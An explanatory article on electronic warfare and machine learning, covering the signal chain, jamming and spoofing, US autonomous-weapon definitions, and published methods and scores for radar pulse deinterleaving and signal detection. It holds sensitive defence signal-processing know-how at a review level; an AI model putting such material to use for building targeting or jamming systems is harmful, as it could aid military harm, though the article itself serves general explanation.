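# Machine learning in electronic warfare, and how jamming can weaken human control of weapons

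## What is electronic warfare, and what are the steps of its signal chain?

Electronic warfare is military action to use the electromagnetic spectrum, to deny it to an opponent, or to protect one's own use of it. The spectrum is the full range of electromagnetic frequencies, and the part that matters most to armed forces is radio. Soldiers talk over it, and pilots use it to steer drones. Radars find aircraft and ships by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. Satellite navigation receivers, including GPS, work out their position from faint timing signals sent by satellites. Anyone with a suitable antenna can listen to such signals or transmit on top of them. Armies have long done both. IEEE's *Electronic Warfare*, an overview by the engineers' professional association, traces the field's roots to the radio jamming and direction-finding of the two world wars.

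Much of the work is already automatic, because the signals change faster than people can react. Casterline, Watkins and colleagues (2022) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, in *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management*, put the time for countering an adaptable radar at milliseconds or microseconds, whereas a human operator needs seconds. Most existing automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, is an attempt to automate the parts that such rules handle badly.

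### The three branches

US doctrine divides electronic warfare into electronic support, electronic attack and electronic protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), written for members of the US Congress, briefly defines each.

Electronic support means finding, identifying and cataloguing transmissions. A dashboard radar detector does this on a small scale when it picks up a police speed radar and warns the driver, without transmitting anything itself. Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy to degrade or deny an enemy's use of the spectrum. A phone jammer in a cinema, which many countries forbid, similarly stops every phone in the hall from connecting. Electronic protection keeps the spectrum usable for one's own side. Bluetooth headphones do something similar when they hop between channels many times a second, so that a busy Wi-Fi router nearby spoils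 only a little of the sound.

The branches depend on one another. A jammer needs electronic support to find the right frequency, and a radar that hops between frequencies for its own protection also becomes harder to recognise.

### Jamming, spoofing and accident

Interference is any unwanted signal that disturbs a receiver, whatever its cause. Jamming is deliberate interference meant to stop a receiver from recovering its signal. Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real.

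In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" used music to explain the difference between jamming and spoofing. A drone's signal to its operator is like a song from a speaker. The crudest way to jam it is to use a much bigger speaker. A listener might still pick out the words, so a subtler jammer plays a second rapper at the same speed, which makes the two voices hard to separate. In spoofing, the listener can follow the song, but it is the wrong one. The officer's unit has done this by sending drones false commands while posing as their operators. A jammed satellite navigation receiver gives no position, which its user usually notices, while a spoofed one gives a false position that looks fine.

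Accidental interference can have the same effect as jamming. Two friendly radios may share a channel, or an aircraft's transmitters may drown out its own receivers. Casterline and colleagues count both on-board and external interference among the normal operating conditions for military receivers. A crew that loses a signal may not know at first whether the cause is enemy jamming or badly planned frequency assignments.

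### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Interference can affect weapons because people steer, watch and stop many of them by radio. *AI in the aether*, a Brookings paper on military information conflict, describes a dilemma in which effective electronic warfare can inhibit human control over unmanned weapons, and better blocking of remote control strengthens the technical case for weapons that operate without it. Human control here means people's ability to know what a weapon will attack, decide whether it should, and stop it in time.

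The most often cited definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more action from an operator. The category covers operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can watch and override but which need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

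A semi-autonomous weapon may still track targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot, and steer itself through the last part of its flight, which engineers call terminal guidance. The distinction depends on who chooses the target, so a drone that uses its own camera to fly the final few hundred metres to a vehicle its pilot chose is semi-autonomous even if the radio link has failed. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

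That line is less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A weapon's technical capacity doesn't settle its class either. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. The Israeli Harpy, an electronic warfare weapon dating from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters without such approval. It is arguably autonomous under the American definition, which makes it one of the oldest candidates for the label.

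The directive's definition of weapon "failure" also lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes, and designers must limit the probability and consequences of failure. The definitions above date from January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

### One radar signal through the chain

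The signal chain is the series of steps between a pulse arriving at the antenna and a decision about it. Suppose a patrol aircraft is listening off a coast where two radars are operating, one on a ship and one on land. (The numbers that follow are invented but realistic in size.) In electronic warfare, an emitter is any transmitting device, whether radar or radio.

The first step is detection, which takes in raw radio energy from the antenna and outputs a notice that a pulse is present, with a recording of that brief moment. Radars may operate anywhere across several gigahertz of spectrum, and Casterline and colleagues note that traditional receivers often cannot watch it all at once and scan a set of narrow channels instead. A receiver on the wrong channel misses the pulse. Some radars also spread low power over a wide band, which makes their pulses hard to distinguish from noise.

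Next comes measurement. The equipment reduces the recording to a short row of numbers, the pulse descriptor word, usually written

$$p_i = (\mathrm{TOA}_i, \mathrm{DOA}_i, \mathrm{RF}_i, \mathrm{PW}_i, \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

for the $i$-th pulse: its time of arrival, direction of arrival, radio frequency, pulse width and pulse amplitude (its strength). The ship's radar might yield a pulse at 9.41 gigahertz, one microsecond wide, from the north-east. The row holds far less data than the recording, which makes the later steps feasible at speed. It also loses detail, and an error in any of the numbers carries over into everything that follows.

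The descriptor words for pulses from all the radars in range arrive in one stream, in time order, with nothing to mark which radar sent which pulse. Deinterleaving sorts this mixture into one stream per emitter. The time between the starts of two successive pulses from one radar is called the pulse repetition interval. Suppose this interval is 1.0 milliseconds for the ship's radar and 0.7 for the land radar. If the aircraft receives pulses at 0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.2 milliseconds, the gaps between neighbouring pulses are 0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and none of them matches either radar's interval. The interval depends on successive pulses from the same radar, so no single descriptor word contains it.

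Formally, deinterleaving means splitting a set of pulses into $K$ non-overlapping groups, one for each emitter, when $K$ is unknown. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (2025), a review of the methods by researchers at Shandong University of Science and Technology, describes a perfect split as almost impossible in practice because receivers lose pulses, register false ones and measure the rest with error.

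Once the land radar's pulses are in their own stream, the system can try to recognise the radar's modulation and operating mode. Modulation is the pattern a transmitter impresses on its wave, such as a steady sweep in frequency during each pulse or a code of sudden shifts in phase. The mode is what the radar is doing at the time, such as searching a wide area or tracking one aircraft. The system uses the sorted descriptor words and, where the receiver has kept it, the recording of the pulse itself. It outputs one label for the modulation and one for the mode, such as "frequency sweep" and "tracking". Pulse width helps identify the mode, since a radar may use one width to search and another to track.

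Identification uses those labels and the stream's frequencies, pulse widths and intervals to name the emitter, usually as a type of radar. With fine enough measurement, it can identify an individual set by small hardware differences from others of the same make.

Threat assessment then combines each emitter's name and mode with what the crew knows of the situation to sort emitters into friendly, neutral and threatening. Casterline and colleagues describe this kind of judgement in Bayesian terms, meaning that one considers several hypotheses and adjusts their relative likelihood as evidence comes in. Suppose the crew thinks the land radar is three times as likely to be searching as tracking their aircraft. Then its pulses change to a form six times as common in tracking as in searching. Multiplying the odds of tracking, one to three, by six gives six to three, so tracking is now twice as likely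 as searching.

The next step is to choose a response to the ranked threats: warn the crew, turn away, keep listening, or jam. The choice is constrained by a limited supply of receivers, transmitters and time, and sensing and jamming compete for the same equipment. Planners have traditionally divided up the equipment before a mission, with an operator making changes during the flight, but Casterline and colleagues judge that the number of adaptable targets is becoming too large for this method.

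The last step is to assess the effect. Nobody on the aircraft can see the opponent's screen, so the evidence is mostly the radar's later pulses. If the land radar switches from tracking back to searching, the jamming may have worked, or the radar's crew may have lost interest. This assessment guides the next choice of response, so a mistake can keep a useless technique running.

### Emitter libraries and the radars that strain them

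Identification has traditionally worked by lookup. The aircraft carries a library of known emitters, listing the frequencies, pulse widths, repetition intervals and modulations that earlier reconnaissance recorded for each. The system compares a cluster of new descriptor words with the entries and reports the one that fits. That match can also determine which preprogrammed jamming technique to use, so it can settle two steps of the chain. The method is quick, and an analyst can read the entry to see why the system chose it.

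Looking a signal up in a library works only if somebody has recorded that signal before. That was a fair assumption when a radar's behaviour was fixed in its analogue hardware, because a new signal meant a new machine, and analysts had time to record and describe it. In a software-defined radar, programs produce the waveform, so users can change the frequency, pulse width and pulse intervals without touching the hardware. They may also save some settings for wartime. One such radar can switch behaviour from moment to moment, so that its pulses seem to come from several emitters. Widening the ranges in each library entry catches more of this variation, but the entries then start to overlap and the lookup returns several names for one signal.

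### What training a classifier means

A classifier is a program that assigns a measurement one label from a list. To train one, engineers collect correctly labelled examples, such as radar pulses marked as having a frequency sweep or a phase code. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to minimise its errors on those examples. The engineers test the result on examples kept out of training, since a program can fit its training data closely and still fail on new data. Most recent classifiers for radio signals are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units with very many weights. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

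A typical network's last step converts the raw score $z_k$ for each label into a share of confidence, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three modulations become 67%, 24% and 9%. The shares always add up to 100%, so the network still divides its confidence among these three labels when it receives a fourth kind of signal that was not in its training data. Like the library, a plain classifier therefore handles unfamiliar signals poorly. Adding a label requires collecting new examples and retraining. Open-set recognition methods are designed to also detect inputs that belong to no known class.

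Supervised learning trains a program on labelled examples. Clustering, an unsupervised method, groups similar measurements without labels, which suits deinterleaving because the number of emitters is unknown. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward, which suits it to choosing a response. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has applied machine learning to adaptive jamming in two programmes, BLADE for communications and ARC for radar. Engineers use the term cognitive electronic warfare when one system senses, decides and adapts with little or no human input between the steps.

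| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where machine learning comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radio energy from the antenna | Notice of a pulse, with a recording | Proposed, to discard unimportant detections early |
| Measurement | Recording of the pulse | Pulse descriptor word | Tried, to estimate direction and frequency |
| Deinterleaving | Mixed descriptor words | One stream per emitter | Tried, with many kinds of neural network |
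| Modulation and mode | One sorted stream, with recordings if kept | Labels for waveform and activity | Tried |
| Identification | Labels and measured parameters | Type of emitter, or the individual set | Tried |
| Threat assessment | Identity, mode and situation | Ranked list of threats | Proposed, as a weighing of hypotheses |
| Choice of response | Threats and available equipment | Warning, manoeuvre, more listening or jamming | Tried, for adaptive jamming and for sharing out equipment |
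| Assessment of effect | The emitter's later signals | Estimate of whether the response worked | Tried, as feedback for adaptive jamming |

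## How can machine learning sort a mixture of radar pulses by transmitter?

Engineers had workable methods for deinterleaving in the 1980s. They filtered pulses by frequency and direction, then looked for regular timing in the remaining pulses. The timing step is simple enough to do by hand, and most of what researchers have since tried with machine learning is a response to its failures.

### Counting time differences

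Suppose radar A has a pulse repetition interval of 100 microseconds, and its pulses arrive at 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 microseconds. Radar B has an interval of 130 microseconds, and its pulses arrive at 30, 160, 290 and 420. The receiver has only the merged list: 0, 30, 100, 160, 200, 290, 300, 400, 420. As in the earlier two-radar example, the gaps between neighbouring pulses show no regular pattern.

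A difference histogram takes every pair of pulses, subtracts the earlier arrival time from the later one, and counts how often each result occurs. Suppose radar A sends five pulses 100 time units apart and radar B sends four pulses 130 apart. The nine pulses make 36 pairs. The difference 100 occurs four times and 130 occurs three times, while the 20 pairs that combine a pulse from A with one from B give 20 different values. A radar's regular interval therefore produces a peak in the histogram, while the differences between pulses from separate radars are spread over many values.

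The program then picks a peak, here 100, and steps through the list in jumps of that length, removing the pulses it lands on. The remaining pulses are at 30, 160, 290 and 420, and a second count gives their interval as 130.

| Time difference (microseconds) | All nine pulses | A's pulse at 200 missing | A's pulses jittered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (A's true interval) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 (false multiple) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
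| 300 (false multiple) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 400 (false multiple) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 130 (B's true interval) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 260 (false multiple) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 390 (false multiple) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each difference between A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even in the clean case, the difference 200 occurs as often as radar B's true interval, although no radar here has an interval of 200. A program that treated 200 as a radar's interval would remove every second pulse of radar A and report two radars instead of one.

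Lost pulses make this worse. If the receiver misses one of radar A's five pulses, the one at 200, two of the four 100s disappear. This halves the peak at the true interval, leaving it level with the peak at the false multiple 300.

Jitter, a deliberate small variation in the interval between pulses, can remove the peak. If radar A's pulses arrive at 0, 106, 197, 305 and 400, the average interval is still 100, but the actual intervals are 106, 91, 108 and 95, so nothing is counted at 100. Counting everything from 90 to 110 together recovers the four intervals, but it also includes two accidental differences between pulses from different radars, 93 and 110. According to *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving*, histogram methods typically fail once jitter exceeds 10 to 15% of the average interval. Above roughly 100,000 pulses a second, false peaks often hide the true ones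 even without jitter.

The method has two classic versions. The cumulative difference histogram (CDIF) uses all pairs of pulses, which takes a lot of computation when there are many pulses, since 1,000 pulses make 499,500 pairs. The sequential version (SDIF) compares neighbours first, then pulses two places apart, and so on. In the example, pulses two places apart already give 100 three times and 130 twice, with no 200. SDIF needs less computation and produces fewer false peaks, but lost pulses affect it more, because a gap changes which pulses count as two places apart. The Hough transform, another timing method, is borrowed from image processing and counts how many pulses fit each combination of interval and starting time. It still works with 30 to 40% of pulses missing, but the number of combinations grows very quickly when radars vary their intervals in complicated ways.

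### Clustering on several features

Clustering methods use the rest of the descriptor word as well as the timing. They treat each pulse as a point in a space with one axis per measurement, and look for groups of nearby points. Direction is especially useful because a radar can change its frequency between pulses, while the bearing of the ship carrying it barely changes in that time.

The best-known algorithm, K-means, needs the number of groups in advance, which the receiver does not know. DBSCAN does not need that number. It joins points that have enough neighbours within a set radius and treats isolated points as noise, but a single radius rarely suits both crowded and sparse groups. Its successor, HDBSCAN, works through a range of densities and keeps the groups that persist across them. The user mainly has to choose the smallest size that counts as a group.

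Even when clustering works well, a cluster may not correspond to one radar, since a radar that switches among four frequencies makes four clusters. In *Deinterleaving RADAR emitters with optimal transport distances*, Mottier, Chardon and Pascal (2023) set the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to produce too many clusters rather than too few, because a cluster that mixes two radars is hard to repair. On 8,917 simulated pulses from three emitters, it produced 11 clusters.

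They merged clusters that were active at similar times, because a radar's beam sweeps past the receiver at particular moments and all of that radar's clusters should be active then. They measured similarity by the optimal transport distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Suppose one cluster has half its energy at 0 seconds and half at 10. A cluster with the same pattern is at distance 0. A cluster with half its energy at 5 seconds and half at 15 is at distance 5, because all the energy has to move by 5 seconds. The program keeps merging the closest clusters until a statistical test indicates that two sets of arrival times probably do not share a source. This recovered the three emitters but discarded 4.5% of the pulses as outliers.

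The same team then simulated 10,044 pulses from three emitters. One used intervals of 70 and 110 microseconds, another used more than a dozen values, mostly between 85 and 110, and the third used values from 95 to 100. Neither a cumulative histogram nor the PRI transform, a more refined way of searching for intervals, could pick out the emitters, even though the researchers knew which intervals to look for. Their own method separated all three. However, they had designed the scene to be hard for timing methods, and it contained only three emitters. The merging rule would also tend to confuse two radars whose beams swept past the receiver at the same moments.

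### Networks with a fixed list of answers

Neural networks were first used in this field mostly as classifiers. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state forward, so its output for one pulse can depend on earlier ones. A bidirectional version also processes the sequence in reverse, so its output can depend on later pulses too. This helps with sorting because a pulse belongs to a regular train if other pulses arrive one interval before and one interval after it.

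In *A Radar Signal Deinterleaving Method Based on Semantic Segmentation with Neural Network*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) at China's National University of Defense Technology sorted radar pulses with a method adapted from image processing, where a network labels every pixel as road, car or sky. Their network receives 1,000 gaps between the arrival times of successive pulses and gives each pulse one label from a fixed list, such as "constant interval between 20 and 40", "constant interval between 40 and 60" or "noise".

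The researchers tested recurrent networks on simulated streams against the sequential histogram and the PRI transform. With four radars at constant intervals, the best network labelled 98.2% of pulses correctly, against 92% for the histogram. Its lead was largest with three radars that each cycled through seven different intervals, where it reached 95.8%, against 83.2% for the histogram and 41% for the PRI transform. In a mixture of constant and varying intervals, the network scored 91.5% and the histogram 90.1%. The histogram's scores could change with different thresholds, which the researchers set by hand.

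The weakness of this method is its fixed list of classes. If two radars fall into the same class, the network gives their pulses the same label and does not separate them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the classes finer, for example by adding frequency and pulse width. This would make shared labels less common, but someone would still have to decide before training which kinds of radar the system will meet.

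Contests can rely on the same assumption. A Chinese competition on electromagnetic data was organised by a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group with a university in Xi'an and others. It released clean recordings of 12 radar signal types for training. The test streams mixed 4, 8 or all 12 of those types, with added noise and measurement errors, and the hardest contained about 2.6 million pulses. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* cites a network by Hu and colleagues that labelled more than 88.68% of pulses correctly with all 12 types active. The review also lists a transformer that exceeded 89% for four radars with 80% of the pulses lost. Most groups simulate their own data, so these percentages cannot be used to rank the methods.

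A newer Chinese design combines a network of this kind with deliberate over-splitting. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual PRI-Assisted Radar Signal Sorting With a Dual-Path Network*, first divide the pulses of 12 simulated radars into 100 clusters by frequency, width and direction. With so many clusters, each is likely to contain pulses from only one radar. They then measure the time between successive pulses in each cluster, which they call a virtual interval. If radar A from the earlier example loses its pulse at 200, the virtual interval from 100 to 300 is 200, the sum of two true intervals. This is still evidence about the radar's rhythm, and the method doesn't need to estimate the true interval first.

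A neural network then labels each cluster by emitter, using both single pulses and short sequences of pulses, and the system merges clusters with the same label. Wu and colleagues report that virtual intervals raised accuracy by 14% on simulated data, which included missing pulses and operating modes absent from training. The labels cover only radars in the training set, so the system can handle a known radar behaving in a new way but has no label for a new radar.

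They also exclude the case where two radars coincide in frequency, pulse width and direction, because such radars are hard to separate using descriptor words alone. For signals that overlap this heavily, Hinderer (2022), in *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning*, trained a network to separate two signals directly from the raw waveform instead of a pulse list, which required a lot of computing and training data.

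### Scoring a sort

When a program groups pulses without naming the emitters, its accuracy can't be measured as the share of correct labels. Researchers instead compare its groups with the true grouping by emitter. In the nine-pulse example, a program might keep radar B's four pulses together but split radar A's into two groups, one with 0, 100 and 200 and the other with 300 and 400.

The Rand index is the share of pulse pairs that the program correctly groups together or keeps apart. The program wrongly separates radar A's first three pulses from its last two, which gets six of the 36 pairs wrong and gives a score of 30/36, or 0.83. Random groupings also get many pairs right, so the adjusted Rand index rescales the score to make chance agreement 0 and a perfect match 1. The adjusted score is 0.65.

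Homogeneity measures how far each group contains pulses from only one emitter. It is 1 here, because no group mixes radars. Completeness measures how far each emitter's pulses end up in one group, and comes to 0.65. The V-measure combines homogeneity $h$ and completeness $c$:

$$V = \frac{2hc}{h+c} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.65}{1.65} \approx 0.79$$

A program that threw all nine pulses into one group would have perfect completeness but zero homogeneity, and so a V-measure of 0.

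Adjusted mutual information is closely related. Mutual information, $MI$, measures how much a pulse's group reveals about its emitter. With $U$ for the program's division, $V$ for the true one, $H$ for the entropy of a division (roughly, how finely and evenly it spreads the pulses) and $E$ for the value expected by chance,

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{MI(U,V) - E[MI(U,V)]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right) - E[MI(U,V)]}$$

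Without the two chance terms, this score is the V-measure. The correction matters most when there are many groups with few pulses in each, because random sorting then gets a higher V-measure than it should.

### Learning distances instead of labels

Metric learning does not require a fixed number of emitters, because the network does not have to name them. The network turns each pulse into a point, called an embedding, and learns to place pulses from the same emitter close together and pulses from different emitters far apart. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then find the groups.

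Gunn, Hosford and colleagues (2025) applied this to radar pulses in *Radar Pulse Deinterleaving with Transformer Based Deep Metric Learning*. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Hosford worked at Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence. Their embeddings come from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its central operation, attention, recalculates each pulse's representation as a weighted combination of all the pulses in the recording, with weights that depend on what the network has learned. A single descriptor word means little by itself, but attention lets the network relate the pulse at 300 in the example directly to those at 100 and 200, whatever arrived in between. The network takes the usual five measurements for each pulse and outputs a point with eight coordinates.

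Training uses groups of three pulses: an anchor $z$, a positive $z^+$ from the same emitter, and a negative $z^-$ from another. With $d$ for the distance between two embeddings and $\alpha$ for a margin, the triplet loss is

$$L = \max\{\,d(z,z^+) - d(z,z^-) + \alpha,\ 0\,\}$$

The team set the margin to 1.9. If the positive is at distance 0.5 from the anchor and the negative at 2.0, the loss is $0.5 - 2.0 + 1.9 = 0.4$. The negative is four times as far away, but the gap between the two distances is only 1.5, less than the margin, so training still moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative farther away. If the negative were at 2.5, the sum would be below zero, so the loss would be 0 and this triplet would not change the network.

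A recording of 1,000 pulses contains on the order of a billion possible triplets, and many soon satisfy the margin. Including those in the average would dilute the effect of the rest, so the team averaged the loss only over triplets that still violated the margin. Training requires labels, but the trained network can turn a new recording into points without them, and HDBSCAN then groups the points.

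The team simulated 100,000 recordings for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for the final evaluation. Each recording held 1,000 pulses from 2 to 20 emitters. One baseline was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network of about the same size, trained with the same loss. The other ran HDBSCAN directly on the descriptor words to show how much the embeddings contribute.

| Method | Adjusted mutual information | Adjusted Rand index | V-measure | Homogeneity | Completeness |
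|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer embeddings | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.884 | 0.938 | 0.853 |
| GRU embeddings | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.852 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Raw descriptor words | 0.761 | 0.610 | 0.765 | 0.899 | 0.697 |

The learned embeddings clearly help, but the transformer's advantage over the recurrent network is smaller. The transformer scored 0.032 higher on adjusted mutual information but only 0.006 higher on the adjusted Rand index, and it scored lower on completeness. The recurrent network also came closer to the true number of emitters, with a typical error of 2.6 against the transformer's 3.1.

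The transformer usually splits emitters into too many groups, while the recurrent network tends to merge them. Gunn and colleagues prefer splitting because a later step could join related groups. Mottier and colleagues made the same choice in their clustering method. Until that later step exists, a crew using such a system would see more radars on its display than are really there.

Oddly, all the methods did badly with fewer than five emitters, which should be the easy case. Since raw clustering failed in the same way, the team blamed the data or HDBSCAN rather than the training. With few emitters, one radar often accounts for most of the 1,000 pulses, and HDBSCAN then tends to break up that large group. A patrol aircraft off a quiet coast would be in this situation.

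### A public dataset and a challenge

Like nearly all work in the field, the 2025 test used a private simulator, so other groups could not test their methods on the same pulses. Gunn, Hosford and colleagues (2026) responded with *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset*, a public collection of 6,000 recordings, called pulse trains, containing almost 3 billion pulses. They simulated the pulses because correctly labelled recordings of real radars are scarce. The signals imitate 68 types of transmitter, including radars that hop between frequencies or vary the interval between pulses.

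Half of the trains simulate a receiver that covers all frequencies up to 18 gigahertz at once. The other half simulate one that steps through the spectrum in 500-megahertz bands and misses everything outside the current band. This second kind resembles much real equipment and leaves long gaps in each radar's stream. An average train has about 960,000 pulses for the all-frequency receiver and 30,000 for the scanning one.

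The scenes are also much more crowded than in the 2025 test. The average train has 32 emitters with the all-frequency receiver and 41 with the scanning one. Gunn and colleagues put the maximum at 110, although their summary statistics show no train with more than 90. Some emitters dominate their trains. In the most extreme case, one emitter sends 99.7% of the pulses, which the team concedes is probably exaggerated. The simulated signals travel in straight lines without reflections.

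The accompanying Turing Deinterleaving Challenge ranks programs by their median V-measure on test trains, without giving them the number of emitters. The median is barely affected by a few unusual trains, but it also ignores how badly a program does on the worst half of the trains. The V-measure is not corrected for chance, which may inflate scores in scenes with many small emitters. Teams can submit scores privately, to respect defence secrecy, so the public leaderboard may not show the best systems.

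### How well do the newest methods do?

In September 2026, Agnihotri and Kaur published *Physics-Guided Deep Metric Learning with Continuous Time Embeddings*, with scores on the dataset far below those of the 2025 test. They cut the pulse streams into windows of 256 pulses, which contained about nine active emitters on average. They kept the sequence of transformer, embeddings and HDBSCAN, but replaced the triplet loss with a related one that compares each pulse with all the others in its window at once.

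The main score is F1, computed after matching predicted groups one to one with true emitters in the way that fits best. It combines the share of a group's pulses that come from its matched emitter with the share of that emitter's pulses that the group caught. The best version of the system reached an F1 of 0.58 and a V-measure of 0.42. Its main fault was still over-splitting, as it found about 19 groups for nine emitters. Clustering raw descriptor words gave an F1 of 0.38, and a classical difference histogram gave 0.44.

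A transformer trained as an ordinary classifier did slightly better on F1, at 0.584, and clearly better on V-measure, at 0.48. Metric learning is meant to outperform classifiers when the number of emitters is unknown, so this result counts against it. But the comparison is questionable because Agnihotri and Kaur describe the classifier as having five classes, yet report that it found an average of 12.1 groups per window, more than five classes can produce.

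They also tested whether physical knowledge could help choose among saved versions of the network, favouring those whose pulse groups had steady intervals or plausible changes of bearing. This did not improve the F1 on the dataset. On simpler simulated streams with five emitters, where scores were around 0.83, the interval check raised scores slightly when 10 or 20% of pulses were missing and lowered them when 30% were missing. All these differences were small compared with the variation between streams.

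#### Telling the network how much time has passed

Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers need some way to represent it. The usual method is to number the elements of a sequence. In the hand-worked example, the first three pulses arrive at 0, 30 and 100 microseconds. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 loses the information that the second gap is more than twice as long as the first. Gunn and colleagues found that such numbering slightly hurt performance and left it out, since the five measurements already included arrival time.

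Agnihotri and Kaur instead encoded the arrival times themselves, passing each one through sine and cosine waves of many different lengths. This raised F1 from 0.375 with numbering to 0.874, and V-measure from 0.453 to 0.848. An improvement makes sense because a radar's rhythm consists of elapsed times, but its size is less certain. The same approach achieved an F1 of only 0.58 on the main benchmark, so the comparison probably used easier data. A separate test of window lengths, with one round of training on 49 windows from a single file, also gave 0.874. The comparison did not include the 2025 design that used no extra encoding.

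#### What "open-world" means here

Agnihotri and Kaur call their evaluation open-world. They split each of ten large files from the dataset by time, using the first 70% of the pulses for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. They left a buffer of 256 pulses between the parts so that no window could span two of them.

This keeps the test pulses out of training, but the last part of a file continues the same simulated scene as the first. Many of the same transmitters are presumably still active, at the same positions and with similar frequencies and pulse widths, so the network can benefit from having already learned to separate those radars. Here "open-world" means only that the program isn't given the number of emitters in a window, not that the emitters are new, which is the harder problem of open-set recognition.

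The September study's V-measure of 0.42 comes from 1,849 windows that overlap by half and cover only about 240,000 pulses. The dataset has 500 separate pulse trains reserved for testing, with about 794 million pulses, which would give a stronger test. The 0.42 is therefore not a challenge score, and the same system could score higher or lower on the reserved trains. Its performance is more likely to drop on unfamiliar scenes.

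#### Speed

An electronic warfare receiver also has to sort pulses as fast as they arrive. Agnihotri and Kaur timed their system on a single Apple graphics processor and measured about 15,000 pulses a second. For a window of 256 pulses, the transformer took 2 milliseconds and HDBSCAN, which ran on the CPU, took almost 15. Clustering took 88% of the time, so a faster neural network would hardly raise the rate. With windows of 512 pulses, the rate fell to about 9,400 a second.

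The figure of 15,000 pulses a second overstates the working speed because it is the window length divided by the processing time. When windows overlap by half, each one adds only 128 new pulses, so the system processes about 7,600 new pulses a second. That would be enough for the dataset's scanning receiver, which collects roughly 3,000 a second, but it is well short of the 100,000 a second at which false peaks begin to overwhelm histogram methods. HDBSCAN also numbers its groups afresh in every window, so a working system would need another step to recognise that group 4 in one window and group 7 in the next are the same radar.

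## How can machine learning recognise a signal and identify its transmitter?

A receiver has to detect pulses before it can sort them by transmitter, and the sorted streams still have to be identified. Machine learning can help with both detection and identification. More specific identification generally requires a stronger signal.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

Every receiver adds some random noise of its own, and a weak signal can disappear in it. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two powers, usually in decibels (dB):

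$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the noise's power, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

Suppose the patrol aircraft from the earlier example receives the ship's radar at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB from 50 kilometres away (again an invented figure). A radio wave's power falls with the square of the distance, so at 100 kilometres the aircraft receives a quarter as much power and the ratio drops to 4 dB. It reaches 0 dB at about 160 kilometres. For a ratio of 25 dB, the aircraft would have to come within about 9 kilometres of the ship.

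### Finding a signal in noise

A detector usually works on the receiver's raw output, a rapid series of samples. Each sample is a pair of numbers, called I and Q (in-phase and quadrature), which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The point's distance from the centre gives the signal's strength at that instant, and its angle gives the phase, or position within the wave's cycle.

Engineers had good detectors long before neural networks. An energy detector adds up the power of the samples and reports a signal if the total passes a threshold, so it works even when the signal's shape is unknown. A matched filter multiplies the samples by an exact copy of the expected signal and adds up the results. No detector can do better, but a listener rarely has an exact copy of an opponent's signal. A third method checks whether one frequency holds an unusually large share of the power, and works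 very well for pure tones.

A neural network can improve on the energy detector at most up to the performance of the matched filter. Anders, Kothari and Buehrer (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Learning to Detect Signals with Unknown Parameters*, measured this gain on simulated sequences, each 500 samples long and lasting about a quarter of a millisecond. Half the sequences contained only noise, and the signals in the other half ranged from −30 to 5 dB. The team tested two learned detectors: a convolutional network, which slides many short filters along the samples and learns which patterns to look for, and a simple classifier that used the output of fixed filters. They limited false alarms to 1% for both.

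The convolutional network was almost 3 dB better than the frequency test at detecting a pure tone, so it could detect a tone about half as strong, or from about 1.4 times as far away. On QPSK, which carries data by switching among four phases, it barely beat the energy detector. On OFDM, the method behind Wi-Fi and 4G, neither learned detector beat the energy detector. An OFDM signal spreads its power over many narrow channels, so a short piece of it looks much like noise. One network trained on all three signal types performed less than 1 dB worse than the specialised versions, which is useful when a receiver can't know in advance which type of signal it will receive.

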